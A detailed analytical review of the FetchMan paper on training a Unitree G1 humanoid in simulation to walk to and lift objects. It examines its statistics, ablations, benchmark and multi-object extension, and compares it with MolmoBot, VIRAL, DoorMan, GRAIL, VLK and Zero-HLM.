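Rayyan and colleagues say that the robot worked in diverse scenes it had not seen before, and they show pictures of some of them. Every real room is new to a policy trained only in simulation, so working in unseen rooms is less of an achievement here than it would be for a robot trained in one real kitchen and tested in another. The diversity of the scenes matters more, but the researchers don't report how many rooms or bowls they used, how high the tables were or how far away the robot started. The task is much easier if the robot starts two steps from the bowl than if it has to cross the room.

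FetchMan also doesn't report whether both policies started from the same positions. If they did, comparing their results at each position could estimate the gain more precisely than treating the two sets of trials as unrelated.

The number of rooms also affects the margin of error, because the calculations above assume that the trials are independent, and trials that share a room or a task may not be. *MolmoB0T* used 40 tasks, ten in each of four places (a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office), and ran each task three times. The best policy put a lint roller on a towel all three times and failed to put it in a basket all three times. A second attempt at the same task therefore gave less information than an attempt at a new one would have. If FetchMan's 30 trials were three attempts at each of ten set-ups, and repetition halved the information in them, the 95% interval for 73.3% would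 widen to about 48% to 89%.

A breakdown of the eight failures would also be useful. The robot may have stopped too far away, closed its gripper beside the rim, dropped the bowl or lost its balance, and each problem would need a different fix. When the MolmoBot team had a wheeled robot open doors, they listed what went wrong in every trial. A hardware fault occurred in five of the nine trials, and the robot's base hit something in two others. Without a similar list for FetchMan, it isn't clear that the 73.3% measures only the policy, because a faulty motor or a loose camera could have caused some of the failures.

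Rayyan and colleagues also don't say what the robot was allowed to do during a successful fetch. In the MolmoBot trials with an arm, a high-speed collision before the object was in place counted as a failure. FetchMan's reward doesn't account for collisions, so it would be useful to know whether the robot knocked anything over in any of the 22 successful fetches. The tests don't show how well the robot works in a room that changes during the fetch. Adrien notes that in ordinary places, unlike in the test, objects, obstacles and people keep moving.

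### Replacing the encoder or the joint commands

Rayyan and colleagues tested how much the transfer depends on two design choices. In one version of the cloned policy, they replaced DINOv3 with SigLIP, another pre-trained image encoder. The other version kept DINOv3 but predicted absolute joint angles instead of delta actions, which are measured from the robot's position at the start of the chunk. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of training steps for the version with absolute angles.

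| Cloned policy | Simulated grasp | Simulated fetch | Real grasp | Real fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, delta actions | 75% | 67% | 16 of 22 | 17 of 30 |
| SigLIP, delta actions | 58% | 42% | 1 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| DINOv3, absolute angles | 62% | 45% | 2 of 12 | 0 of 10 |

Both changes hurt performance in simulation and hurt it much more on the robot. The samples are small, but differences this large would rarely arise by chance. If the encoder made no difference to grasping, SigLIP would have so small a share of the successes in only about 1 in 2,500 comparisons. For absolute angles, the figure is about 1 in 400.

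The zeros in the last column add little to this, and the real grasping trials are better evidence. A policy that grasps only 8% of the time from the standoff would fail ten whole fetches in a row 42% of the time, even if it never made a mistake while walking. Zero successes in ten fetches is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

Rayyan and colleagues attribute the encoder result to DINOv3's stronger geometric features, which they think carry over from simulated to real images without fine-tuning. This is plausible given how the two encoders learn. SigLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and a caption such as "a bowl on a wooden table" is still correct when the bowl moves ten centimetres to the left. DINOv3 had a training phase meant to preserve spatial detail such as the bowl's position.

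But weaker geometry would also hurt in simulation, where the SigLIP version still grasped the bowl in 58% of trials, so something else must have contributed to the drop to 8% on the real robot. Perhaps SigLIP's output differs more between a simulated bowl and a real one, so that the policy receives inputs unlike any in its training. Rayyan and colleagues could check this by photographing a real scene, building a copy of it in the simulator and comparing each encoder's outputs for the two images, but they don't report such a test.

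FetchMan says delta actions help the transfer because their targets are centred near zero. A network that predicts absolute angles has to reproduce the arm's whole posture in every command. An error of only 0.05 radians (about three degrees) at the shoulder moves a hand 45 centimetres away by more than two centimetres, which can be enough to miss the rim. Again, this explains why performance fell in both settings better than it explains why it fell so much more on the real robot.

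### Whether both choices are necessary

Rayyan and colleagues' trials show that two particular alternatives to a frozen DINOv3 encoder and delta actions failed in their system. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the encoder and delta actions are each necessary for zero-shot transfer, and MolmoBot is a counterexample to that conclusion as a general rule.

MolmoBot also learned entirely from simulated demonstrations in MolmoSpaces scenes. Its main policy for a Franka robot arm succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real trials, using a frozen SigLIP encoder and absolute joint angles, the two choices that failed for FetchMan. In these trials, the arm had to place each object as well as grasp it.

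Several differences could explain why SigLIP worked in MolmoBot. The encoder there is part of a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, whose later layers may extract the geometry that FetchMan's much smaller network couldn't. MolmoBot's arm also had a fixed base, and one of its two cameras stayed still beside the workspace.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, though. *MolmoB0T* also describes a small policy, MolmoBot-SPOC, with 108 million trainable parameters and no large language model. It used a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder (a newer version of SigLIP) and absolute joint angles. In the kitchen, it completed 11 of 30 real pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 to 26 successes for the larger MolmoBot policies in the same kitchen. So a small network with this kind of encoder can transfer from simulation to a real arm at least some of the time. Whether it could do so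 on a humanoid, with cameras that sway as it walks, is unknown.

The evidence on joint commands is even more mixed. The MolmoBot team trained two versions of the same policy for the Franka arm, one with absolute angles and one with delta actions, for 200,000 steps each. They were about equally good in simulation, but absolute angles did much better on the real arm, which is the opposite of FetchMan's result.

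The two teams may not have meant the same thing by "delta". Each command in MolmoBot's data is relative to the joints' current positions, which suggests that each step starts from the arm's position at that moment. With such commands, a lagging arm falls further and further short. FetchMan's kind of delta action avoids this problem. If the teams did mean different things, the two results don't conflict. Either way, they show that absolute angles can transfer well to a real robot. For its wheeled robot, the MolmoBot team used delta commands for the torso and arms but didn't report a comparison.

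Rayyan and colleagues also ran these tests only on the cloned policy. They didn't try to fix either alternative with reinforcement learning, longer training or an encoder that adapts to the task. Someone building a similar humanoid system should probably start with DINOv3 and delta actions like FetchMan's, but the tests don't show that other designs can't work.

### FetchMan-Bench

The simulated scores in the table come from *FetchMan-Bench*. Rayyan and colleagues released its 100 fixed starting situations and scoring rules so other groups can test their policies under the same conditions. The benchmark measures the same two success rates as the real trials.

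Keeping the test scenes the same matters because a benchmark can change after its release. *OmniAct* (2026), which presents a policy meant to control many kinds of robot, reports that the test scenes in MolmoSpaces have become harder since they came out, especially those where the robot has to locate an object. Two existing policies scored lower on the current scenes than MolmoSpaces had originally reported. Comparing an older policy's original score with a newer policy's score on the current scenes would therefore underrate the newer policy.

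A hundred trials is few for a simulator, where an extra trial takes only computing time. With 100 trials each, two policies with success rates around 80% have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be reliable. The simulated tests of MolmoBot used 1,000 trials for most tasks, which gives margins of error of about three points or less.

In the four cases where both simulated and real scores exist, FetchMan-Bench got the broad order right. It ranked the refined policy above the cloned one and both above the two altered versions, but it was a poor guide to how far behind the altered versions would be on the robot. A policy that scored 75% at grasping in simulation scored 73% on the robot, while policies that scored 62% and 58% in simulation scored only 17% and 8%. A new policy that grasps the bowl in 60% of simulated trials might therefore be nearly useless on a real G1. The benchmark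 can't detect this because its images are simulated, and a policy can depend on features that real images lack.

Other simulated benchmarks have also ranked policies much as real-world tests do. For *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) built three humanoid tasks both in simulation and in a real room, and three policies ranked similarly in both. On MolmoSpaces' own benchmark, simulated and real success rates are strongly correlated (0.96, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). But even if the correlation is high among policies that all transfer reasonably well, another policy could still fail only on the real robot, as FetchMan's two altered versions did.

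No group outside the project appears to have published a score on FetchMan-Bench by early December 2026. MolmoSpaces has attracted more outside use. On 2,622 of its test episodes with a Franka arm, *OmniAct* reports a success rate of 69.1% for its own policy and 63.0% for MolmoBot. Newer tests for humanoids use their own tasks. Wang and colleagues took some room layouts from MolmoSpaces, but their suite has 234 new tasks, and their comparison of existing humanoid test platforms doesn't include FetchMan-Bench. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated G1 in ten tasks, such as carrying a box to a shelf and loading a dishwasher. None of these scores can be compared with FetchMan's 83%, because the tasks differ. Until another group runs its policy on the same 100 starts, FetchMan-Bench scores can only be used to compare versions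 of FetchMan.

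## From one bowl to many objects

FetchMan's main policy generalizes over scenes, since it can fetch a bowl in rooms that weren't in its training data. Generalizing over objects is harder. A mug, a banana and a pair of scissors need different grasps, and in a room with all three the robot needs some indication of which one to fetch. Generalizing over tasks would mean learning movements that fetching doesn't involve, such as putting something down or opening a drawer. Rayyan and colleagues began to address objects with a second version of the policy and left other tasks to future work.

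The bowl policy needs no instruction because its target is always a bowl. But Kim and colleagues count an average of about 34 to 61 objects per scene that a robot could pick up, depending on the scene set. Once the target varies, the robot may need to walk to a cup in one episode and to a book in another, even when it sees the same image. A policy that didn't receive the object's name would face the imitation gap again, because the target would be hidden from it.

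### Connecting a name to part of an image

DINOv3, the bowl policy's image encoder, learned from images alone, so nothing in its output corresponds to the word "mug". The multi-object version replaces it with dino.txt, which has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs can be compared directly. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) kept an existing image encoder frozen, added two small trainable layers on top, and trained a new text encoder on captioned images. Training made the output for each image similar to the output for its own caption and different from the outputs for other captions.

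A caption describes a whole image, but a robot needs to know where in the image the mug is. Jose and colleagues therefore represented each image by two lists of numbers joined together, one for the image as a whole and one that averages all its patches. Every patch contributes to the average, so training also draws individual patches towards the words that describe them. To find an object, a program compares each patch $f_p$ with the matching half $t$ of the text's numbers:

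$$\text{similarity} = \frac{f_p \cdot t}{\|f_p\|\,\|t\|}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and patches that show a mug should score higher for "mug" than patches of the table. These scores work well enough to outline objects in photographs, even though the training images had no outlines marked.

FetchMan uses the shared space differently. It turns the object's name into a single text token and mixes that token into the image patches by cross-attention. The resulting "grounded" patches should reflect how each part of the image relates to the name. They replace the ordinary patches, and the rest of the policy works as before.

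Rayyan and colleagues don't describe in detail how the text is mixed into the image patches. Cross-attention normally weights several text tokens differently for each patch. With only one token, the weight is always 1, so every patch receives the same addition. Later layers then have to identify which patches match the name, which they can learn to do because they process the patch and the added text together.

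The choice of dino.txt may also have made the policy somewhat less accurate. Jose and colleagues built dino.txt on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. According to *dinov3.seg* (2026), a method for outlining objects in images, versions now exist for both, but Rayyan and colleagues don't specify which they used. If they used the DINOv2 version, the multi-object policy's encoder didn't go through the training phase that preserves spatial detail in DINOv3. That could matter, since the bowl policy did much worse with a different encoder.

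### Results in simulation and on the robot

Rayyan and colleagues generated 350,000 new demonstrations covering every category of object that MolmoSpaces marks as pickable. This would have taken about 93 GPU-hours at the speed at which the bowl data was generated. The new set is more than twice as large as the bowl set but has far fewer examples of each kind of object. If it covered 500 categories equally (the real number isn't reported), each would have 700 demonstrations, compared with 150,000 for the bowl.

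The cloned policy succeeded in 40% of simulated fetches. Reinforcement learning then used the same sparse reward as for the bowl policy, but with 64 groups of eight attempts per update instead of 32 groups. Rayyan and colleagues expected more groups to drop out because every attempt failed, and wanted to keep about as many groups with both successes and failures as in the bowl run.

They also added a small penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy. The usual measure of such drift is the KL divergence, which has a simple form here because both policies draw each noisy step from a bell curve of the same width:

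$$\beta\,\frac{\delta\,\|\hat v_\theta - \hat v_{\text{BC}}\|^2}{2\sigma_\tau^2}$$

Here $\hat v_\theta$ and $\hat v_{\text{BC}}$ are the corrected velocities of the current and the cloned policy, $\delta$ is the step size, $\sigma_\tau$ is the noise level and $\beta$ is 0.01. If training has moved the centre of the bell curve by 0.03 for each of the 240 numbers in a chunk, with a step size of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.5, the penalty for that step is about 0.04. This is small compared with advantages of around 1. The penalty may still be useful with many kinds of object, because an update based on 64 targets could otherwise make the policy worse at other objects.

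Refinement raised the success rate to about 62%. If the test had 100 trials, like the bowl test, the 22-point gain has a standard error of about seven points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But FetchMan does not report results by category, so the policy might fetch cups almost every time and scissors almost never. The paper also gives no separate score for grasping from the standoff, so it is unclear how often the robot walked to the wrong object, stopped in the wrong place or chose a poor grasp. Only walking to the wrong object would be a problem with understanding the name.

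Rayyan and colleagues ran only qualitative trials on the real G1. The robot fetched objects of several categories, but the researchers describe the policy as noticeably less robust than the bowl policy. They conclude that the method can extend to many objects. The successes show that it can work on a real robot, but without a count of attempts it is hard to tell how often. The simulated 62% doesn't help much in estimating this, since two versions of the bowl policy that did moderately well in simulation almost never succeeded on the robot.

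### Two policies that started near 40%

The bowl policy cloned from only 5,000 demonstrations also began at 40%, and reinforcement learning barely improved it. So the starting success rate alone doesn't predict whether refinement will work.

| | Bowl policy with little data | Multi-object policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success after cloning | 40% | 40% |
| Best success after refinement | 42% | About 62% |
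| Demonstrations | 5,000 | 350,000 |
| Targets | Bowls | All pickable categories |
| Image encoder | DINOv3 | dino.txt, with the object's name |
| Groups per update | 32 | 64 |
| Drift penalty ($\beta$) | 0 | 0.01 |

The gains differ by 20 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 10 points if both tests had 100 trials. The difference is probably real, but with one run of each kind, some of it could be due to chance.

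The difference in the number of groups seems too small to explain the result by itself. If the same share of groups was mixed in both runs, the bowl run had half as many useful groups per update. Each update would then be about 1.4 times (√2) as noisy, which should slow learning but not stop it. The drift penalty could have kept noisy updates from damaging the multi-object policy, but the policy can't learn anything new from it. The length of training may also have differed; Rayyan and colleagues don't state the number of updates for the multi-object run.

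The most likely explanation is the amount of demonstration data. The weak bowl policy was trained on too few demonstrations, so it may often have got the bowl's position wrong and failed all eight attempts from the same start. The multi-object policy was trained on 70 times as many, so more of its failures may have come from switching to reaching at the wrong moment, which reinforcement learning can correct more easily.

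This is a guess, because nobody has counted either policy's failures by type. We also don't know whether the multi-object policy had stopped improving with more demonstrations, as the bowl policy had. Repeating the weak bowl run with 64 groups and the drift penalty would be a good test and need no new data. If the policy still failed to improve, we could rule out the settings as the main cause.

### What MolmoBot's scores say about varied objects

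Some drop in success is expected when the targets vary. As evidence, Rayyan and colleagues cite MolmoBot's simulated scores of 100% on bowls and 66.8% on diverse objects. They say MolmoBot trained on a similar range of objects. *MolmoB0T* reports the 66.8%, for a fixed Franka arm that only had to pick objects up. The 100% appears only in a footnote to the FetchMan paper, and the footnote doesn't give the number of trials. If there were only ten trials, a true success rate as low as about 72% would still be compatible with that score.

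The number of trials behind the 66.8% is also uncertain. *MolmoB0T* reports 1,000 in its main results, for a margin of error of three points, but 200 in its appendix and on its project page, which would make the margin about 6.5 points. With either margin, MolmoBot clearly did worse on varied objects than on the few classes in its easier picking test, where the same policy scored 93.5%.

FetchMan's drop from 83% to 62% isn't quite comparable to the difference between MolmoBot's two scores, which appear to come from one policy tested on different objects. FetchMan's scores come from two policies with different encoders and training data. Testing the multi-object policy on bowls alone would help separate the causes. A score near 83% would mean that the other objects are harder, and a much lower one would mean that learning many objects, or switching to dino.txt, had made the policy worse at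 bowls.

After cloning but before reinforcement learning, FetchMan's multi-object policy scored 40%, well below MolmoBot, which learned only by cloning. From this gap, Rayyan and colleagues infer that FetchMan could gain substantially from a large vision-language model, which has already learned to connect many objects with their names. They also suggest fine-tuning the encoder slowly along with the policy, but they had too little computing power to try either idea.

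The gap between 40% and 66.8% is weak evidence for this, because MolmoBot's arm was fixed in place, while FetchMan's robot had to walk to the object. When the MolmoBot team used the same vision-language model on a wheeled robot with two arms, the robot succeeded in 44.8% of simulated picks, close to FetchMan's 40%. The wheeled robot had only 62,300 picking demonstrations, against 781,800 for the fixed arm, and its policy also had to learn three other tasks. The tests used different rooms and starting positions from FetchMan's, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, having to move the whole body may explain much of the gap that Rayyan and colleagues attribute to the model.

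Other results in *MolmoB0T* are more directly relevant to the proposal, but they are mixed. On the wheeled robot, the small policy without a vision-language model succeeded in only 10.5% of picks, although it differed from the larger one in other ways too, including its training tasks. On the fixed arm's easier test, the small policy scored 70.4%, slightly above the 66.2% of MolmoBot-Pi0, which contains a vision-language model with three billion parameters. With varied objects, MolmoBot-Pi0 scored 35.7%, while a policy built on the team's own four-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% using images from a single moment. So a larger model may well help FetchMan, but the choice of model and how it connects to the rest of the policy also matter.

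The best argument for the proposal is an experiment by the MolmoBot team, which raised the number of object classes from ten to 100 while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000. Picking improved in simulation, but on the real arm it soon levelled off, and the policy did about equally well on classes it had and hadn't trained on. The team suggests that a few classes already contain enough different shapes for the policy to learn grasping, and that the vision-language model may handle unfamiliar kinds of object. Each real score came from only 30 trials, so a modest benefit from more classes could have gone unnoticed. If the team is right, FetchMan might gain more from a stronger vision-language model than from demonstrations of more classes.

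### Tasks that remain untested

In both versions of FetchMan, the task ends when the robot lifts the object. MolmoSpaces defines eight tasks, including placing objects, opening and closing drawers, and opening doors, and gives each an automatic check for success. A placement succeeds, for example, if the receptacle supports at least half the object's weight and hasn't moved more than ten centimetres or turned more than 45 degrees. These checks could serve directly as sparse rewards, but someone would have to write a new demonstrator for each task.

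Placing an object would be difficult for a policy without memory. After the robot has put a bowl on a table and opened its gripper, the cameras show much the same view as just before a grasp, so a policy that had learned both tasks might pick the bowl up again. Carrying is untested too, because the policy never practises walking with something in its hand. It has also never had to search for an object, whereas the navigation task in MolmoSpaces starts the robot four to 20 metres from its target, possibly in another room.

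Two-handed work would require changing the commands as well as the data. Adding the left arm and a second gripper would increase each command from 15 numbers to 23. The stored grasps are for a single gripper, so a demonstrator that lifts a large box would also need a way to choose two grasps that work together.

At its 73.3% real-world success rate, the robot would fetch three bowls in a row only about 39% of the time, if the fetches are independent and it gets no second try. Rayyan and colleagues suggest building longer behaviours out of separate skills like fetching. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) took this approach with a G1 in *HomeBody*, using a general-purpose vision-language model to choose among skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. The model also receives the outcome of each action, so it can change its plan after a failure. In a kitchen it hadn't seen before,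 the robot cleared away cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. FetchMan's policy could in principle serve as the fetching skill in such a system, but Rayyan and colleagues haven't tested this.

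## How FetchMan compares with other ways to train humanoids to fetch

FetchMan learns to fetch first from a hand-written script and then from a success signal. Other recent systems learn from scripts alone, from teachers trained by reinforcement learning, or from motions that originally came from people. Most of them also train in simulation and run on a real G1, but each team tests its own tasks.

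### Copying scripts without reinforcement learning

MolmoBot, released in March 2026, is FetchMan's closest relative. *MolmoB0T* describes 1.7 million scripted demonstrations, which its policies copy without any reinforcement learning.

The main policy succeeded 79.2% of the time on the real Franka arm, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. The 40-point gap has a standard error of about six points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

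The MolmoBot team attributes the gap to data, but MolmoBot and π0.5 also have different networks. MolmoBot-Pi0 is a better test of the data's effect because it has the same network design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, but was trained only on simulated data. It clearly beat the π0 trained on real data, so the simulated data did help. But it succeeded in only 46.5% of trials, about seven points more than π0.5, so much of MolmoBot's 40-point lead probably comes from its network.

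Copying may work better for MolmoBot than for FetchMan partly because MolmoBot's arm doesn't have to walk. MolmoBot's training also samples retries after failed grasps three times as often as ordinary moments. Similar examples might have helped FetchMan perform better without reinforcement learning. There is less evidence that scripts alone are enough for a robot that moves around. MolmoBot's wheeled robot gripped the door handle in four of nine real trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults affected some attempts.

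### Copying a teacher trained by reinforcement learning

*VIRAL* (November 2025) first uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher that receives exact positions from the simulator, then trains a camera-based student to copy the teacher.

The teacher gets a separate reward for each stage of the task: walking to a table, putting down one object, picking up another and turning round. For walking, the reward is

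$$r_{\text{walk}} = e^{-4(d-0.45)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object in metres. The reward is 1 at 45 centimetres and about 0.3 at one metre, so the formula tells the teacher where to stop. FetchMan's policy has to find a good stopping distance from the demonstrations and from whether the whole fetch succeeds.

These detailed rewards weren't enough on their own, so the researchers also had people teleoperate 200 demonstrations in simulation, and started each practice attempt from a random moment in one of them. This let the teacher practise grasping before it could walk to the table. It succeeded almost 95% of the time with these starts and less than 10% without them. Training also took a lot of computing power, with 16 graphics cards for the teacher and 64 for the student. With only one or two cards, the teacher never reached a high success rate.

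On the real robot, FetchMan's policy completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles (91.5%), at 20.2 seconds per cycle. The "54 cycles" in the paper's summary appear to be these successes rather than an unbroken run. An expert teleoperator with more than 1,000 hours of practice completed every cycle, at 21.4 seconds per cycle. A teleoperator with about an hour of practice succeeded 73% of the time.

*VIRAL* also supports two of FetchMan's design choices. In its experiments, DINOv3 was the best of the image encoders tried for the student, and the teacher learned the task reliably only with delta actions. However, a delta action in *VIRAL* is a change added to the previous command, which differs from FetchMan's definition.

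*VIRAL* expresses doubt that its approach can extend to thousands of household tasks. Detailed rewards can lead a policy to exploit the simulator or settle for a poor solution, while with a sparse reward the policy may never start learning. The paper says that a few days of good teleoperation can often beat months of simulation work on a particular task. FetchMan avoids the problem with sparse rewards by copying a script first, but someone still has to write the script.

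DoorMan, from many of the same researchers, is the best outside evidence for FetchMan's use of reinforcement learning. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to walk up to a door, open it and go through. Their teacher also learned from rewards for each stage. Whenever the teacher reached a new stage, the program saved the simulator's state so that later attempts could start there. Without these saved states, the teacher never learned to grasp the handle.

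The student learned to copy the teacher through DAgger. Its success rate in simulation levelled off at 50% to 70%, compared with 80% to 90% for the teacher. Xue and colleagues then refined the student with GRPO, using a reward that was mainly a success signal like FetchMan's, with small penalties for jerky movement. The student's success rate rose to between 81% and 86%, depending on the type of door. It also learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never needed to do.

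DAgger and memory are two less demanding remedies that might have helped FetchMan. DoorMan's student was trained with DAgger and had a network that carries information from one moment to the next, yet it still fell well short of its teacher before refinement. It was missing different information from FetchMan's student, though, so memory might help more when a robot only needs to work out whether it has started reaching.

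DoorMan gives less support to FetchMan's claim that reinforcement learning makes the policy better than its demonstrator. Its students levelled off at about their teachers' success rates, and Rayyan and colleagues don't report how often their script succeeds.

On real doors, DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert teleoperators and 60% for non-experts. It was also 23% to 32% faster than the teleoperators. The main text doesn't give the number of real trials, so the three-point lead over the experts may be due to chance.

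### Generating motions or adapting a few examples

A script like FetchMan's can produce only movements that someone has worked out how to program. Climbing stairs and lifting a large box with both arms are hard to program, but people do both all the time, so several systems from 2026 start from human movement.

*GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, gets its movement data from a video generator. The researchers build a 3D scene containing an object and a human figure with the robot's proportions, then render one picture of it. The generator turns the picture into a video of the figure using the object, and software reconstructs the movement in 3D. This is easier than reconstructing movement from ordinary video because the researchers built the scene and already know the camera position, the scale and the object's shape.

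The team transferred over 20,000 of these movements to a simulated G1 and trained controllers to follow them, using 64 graphics cards. It then used the controllers to train camera-based policies. Xie and colleagues report that the real robot succeeded 84% of the time at picking up varied objects and 90% at climbing stairs. GRAIL covers a wider range of movements than FetchMan, but its pipeline has many more parts, including a video generator, several reconstruction programs and two kinds of controller. Chenfanfu Jiang worked on both projects.

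*VLK* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates robot movements inside 3D models of real rooms. The researchers scanned a laboratory and an apartment with a phone, in four furniture layouts each, and turned the scans into models that can be rendered realistically from any viewpoint. A network trained on human motion then generated 48,000 robot movements for each place. The resulting policy takes an image and an instruction such as "pick up the box from the floor" and predicts the next second of whole-body movement, which a separate controller carries out.

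On a real robot, VLK picked up a box from the floor in 34 of 40 trials and from a raised surface in 24 of 40. Wang and colleagues tested it in the two places they had scanned, with the furniture moved around, so the results don't show whether it would work in a new home. The robot also holds boxes between its wrists, which wouldn't work for a cup. In simulation, its success at picking up boxes from raised surfaces rose from 0% with a tenth of the data to 46% with all of it, whereas FetchMan's success rate had stopped rising by the time it was trained on all its data. One possible reason for the difference is that VLK's instruction specifies whether the policy should walk or pick something up.

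Another approach is to record a few demonstrations and adapt them to new positions. HumanoidMimicGen (2026) does this for humanoids by planning new movements around the recorded ones. Like FetchMan, it has separate commands for walking and the upper body. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it in a comparison as not having run on a real robot without real-world training data.

Zero-HLM, released in October, uses the same idea in a digital copy of the test room. A person teleoperates 15 demonstrations of each task in simulation. When the program moves an object, it shifts the recorded hand movements to match. The simulated robot then carries out the new movement, but may stop in slightly the wrong place. Instead of correcting the robot, the program moves the furniture:

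$$x_{\text{new}} = x'_{\text{robot}} + R\,(x_{\text{old}} - x_{\text{robot}})$$

Here $x_{\text{robot}}$ is where the robot should have stopped and $x'_{\text{robot}}$ is where it did stop. $R$ is a rotation that corrects for the robot facing the wrong way. If the robot stops ten centimetres too far left but faces the right way, the program moves the table ten centimetres left too and runs the attempt again. Without this step, the share of attempts that produced a usable demonstration fell from 61% to 16%. FetchMan's script largely avoids the problem because it chooses a grasp after the robot has arrived.

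Yang and colleagues tested three tasks on a real G1: moving a banana to a basket, picking up a hat and placing it on a cabinet, and carrying a basket while closing a cabinet door with one foot. A model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations per task completed 40 of 60 trials (66.7%). The same model trained instead on 100 real demonstrations per task completed 28 (46.7%).

The 20-point advantage comes from using more simulated demonstrations. With 100 per task, the robot completed 26 trials, about the same as with 100 real ones. At the rates that Yang and colleagues report, generating 800 simulated demonstrations per task takes about 38 hours on eight graphics cards, while recording 100 real ones per task by teleoperation takes about eight hours. A person could record roughly 470 real demonstrations per task in 38 hours, but nobody has tested how well the robot would do with those. Simulation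 runs without an operator, though, which may matter more than the total time.

Zero-HLM also had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, generate demonstrations from the same recordings. This matters for FetchMan because a model that could do this reliably might remove the need to write a script for each task. GPT-6 Astra took five to six hours to produce 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks, about nine times as long as Zero-HLM's own method, and produced none for the third in over eight hours. A robot trained on its demonstrations completed only four of 40 real trials.

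### Does FetchMan rely on task-specific rewards?

*VIRAL* relies on task-specific rewards to generate data, with separate formulas for walking, placing, grasping and turning. FetchMan generates its demonstrations without any reward and uses its single success signal only in the later refinement. *Zero-HLM* cites FetchMan and describes both methods as relying on task-specific rewards to generate data, which is misleading for FetchMan.

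A success check is still specific to its task, so a policy for opening drawers would need a different one. But Zero-HLM also needs such checks to determine which simulated attempts to keep, as well as 15 demonstrations per task and rules for recognising events such as a grasp. The criticism would be fairer if it were aimed at FetchMan's script, which is the part that takes real work to adapt to a new task.

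Yang and colleagues also compare eight systems in a table with seven features. Zero-HLM has all seven, while FetchMan has only one, the ability to run on a real robot without real training data. Some of the missing features are real limitations. For example, FetchMan can't use its feet on objects and hasn't opened a door or drawer.

But the table has no column for variety of scenes, which is FetchMan's main strength. It does have a column for automatically reconstructing a real scene in simulation, which FetchMan doesn't need because it can work in rooms that nobody has scanned. Zero-HLM's main advantage in new situations was in handling new positions rather than new scenes. When the robot or the objects started in new positions, it succeeded in 69 of 100 trials, against 23 for the policy trained on real data, because only the simulated demonstrations covered those positions.

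### Does one network have to learn both walking and grasping?

FetchMan trains one policy to control both walking and grasping. HomeBody uses a vision-language model to call separate skills for walking and grasping, which shows that a single policy isn't necessary.

FetchMan isn't fully unified either. Like VIRAL, DoorMan, GRAIL, VLK and Zero-HLM, it builds on a separately trained controller, so the choice is where to divide the work.

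Separate skills clearly help with the problem that limited FetchMan's cloned policy. Once a planner calls the walking skill, that skill doesn't have to work out from an image whether it should be reaching. VLK gets a similar benefit with a single network, because a new instruction marks each new stage. But something still has to decide when the walk is finished, and if a planner stops the robot too early, the grasp will also fail.

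Results for separate stages suggest that getting roughly to the right place is easier than picking up the object. Zero-HLM's robot reached the table in all 20 trials of the banana task but picked up the banana in only 15. VLK's robot reached its target in 39 of 40 walking trials and lifted a box from a raised surface in 24 of 40 lifting trials. Some of the grasps may still have failed because the robot stopped in a poor position, since a walk can count as successful even if it leaves the robot badly placed to grasp.

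The best argument for training walking and grasping together is that FetchMan's reward depends on the whole fetch, so reinforcement learning can adjust where the robot stops according to whether it then grasps the object. A walking skill trained separately doesn't get this feedback unless somebody adds it. However, HomeBody's planner can try something else when a skill fails. A system like HomeBody that used a policy like FetchMan's as its fetching skill would have both advantages.

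### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

| System | Real test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| FetchMan | Walk to a bowl and lift it, in rooms not used in training | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| MolmoBot | Pick up and place varied objects with a fixed arm, in four places | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| VIRAL | Walk to a table, place one object, pick up another and turn, over and over | 54 of 59 (92%) |
| DoorMan | Start one metre from a door, open it and go through | 83% |
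| GRAIL | Pick up varied objects | 84% |
| VLK | Pick up a box from a raised surface, in places scanned for training | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Zero-HLM | Complete one of three long tasks, in a room copied for training | 40 of 60 (67%) |

FetchMan's rank by success rate, fifth of the seven systems in this table, is almost no guide to how good the method is, because the systems did different tasks. MolmoBot's arm doesn't walk. VIRAL's robot has to place an object as well as pick one up, which is harder than FetchMan's task, but it repeats the cycle at the same two tables, which is easier than working in new rooms. Zero-HLM's robot picked up the banana in 15 of 20 trials, but its rate for the whole task is lower because it also had to put the banana in the basket. FetchMan's rate would probably fall too if its robot had to put the bowl down somewhere.

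The small number of trials also makes the comparison uncertain. VIRAL succeeded in 54 of 59 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 82% to 96%. The range for FetchMan is 56% to 86%, so the two ranges overlap even before we consider the differences between the tasks.

Human operators' success rates give a rough measure of how hard each task is. VIRAL's 92% was below the expert's 100%, while DoorMan's 83% was about level with the experts' 80%. Relative to a skilled person using the same leg controller, DoorMan did at least as well as VIRAL despite its lower success rate. Rayyan and colleagues report no human results, so we can't tell how hard their 30 fetches were. They could easily have found out by having someone teleoperate the robot from the same starting positions.

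### What happens when policies share a test

*LocoManiLab* (October 2026) removes many of these differences by testing 12 policies, not including FetchMan, on the same simulated G1 with the same controller. Wang and colleagues trained each policy on 50 tasks that mostly need one skill and, separately, on 50 that combine several skills.

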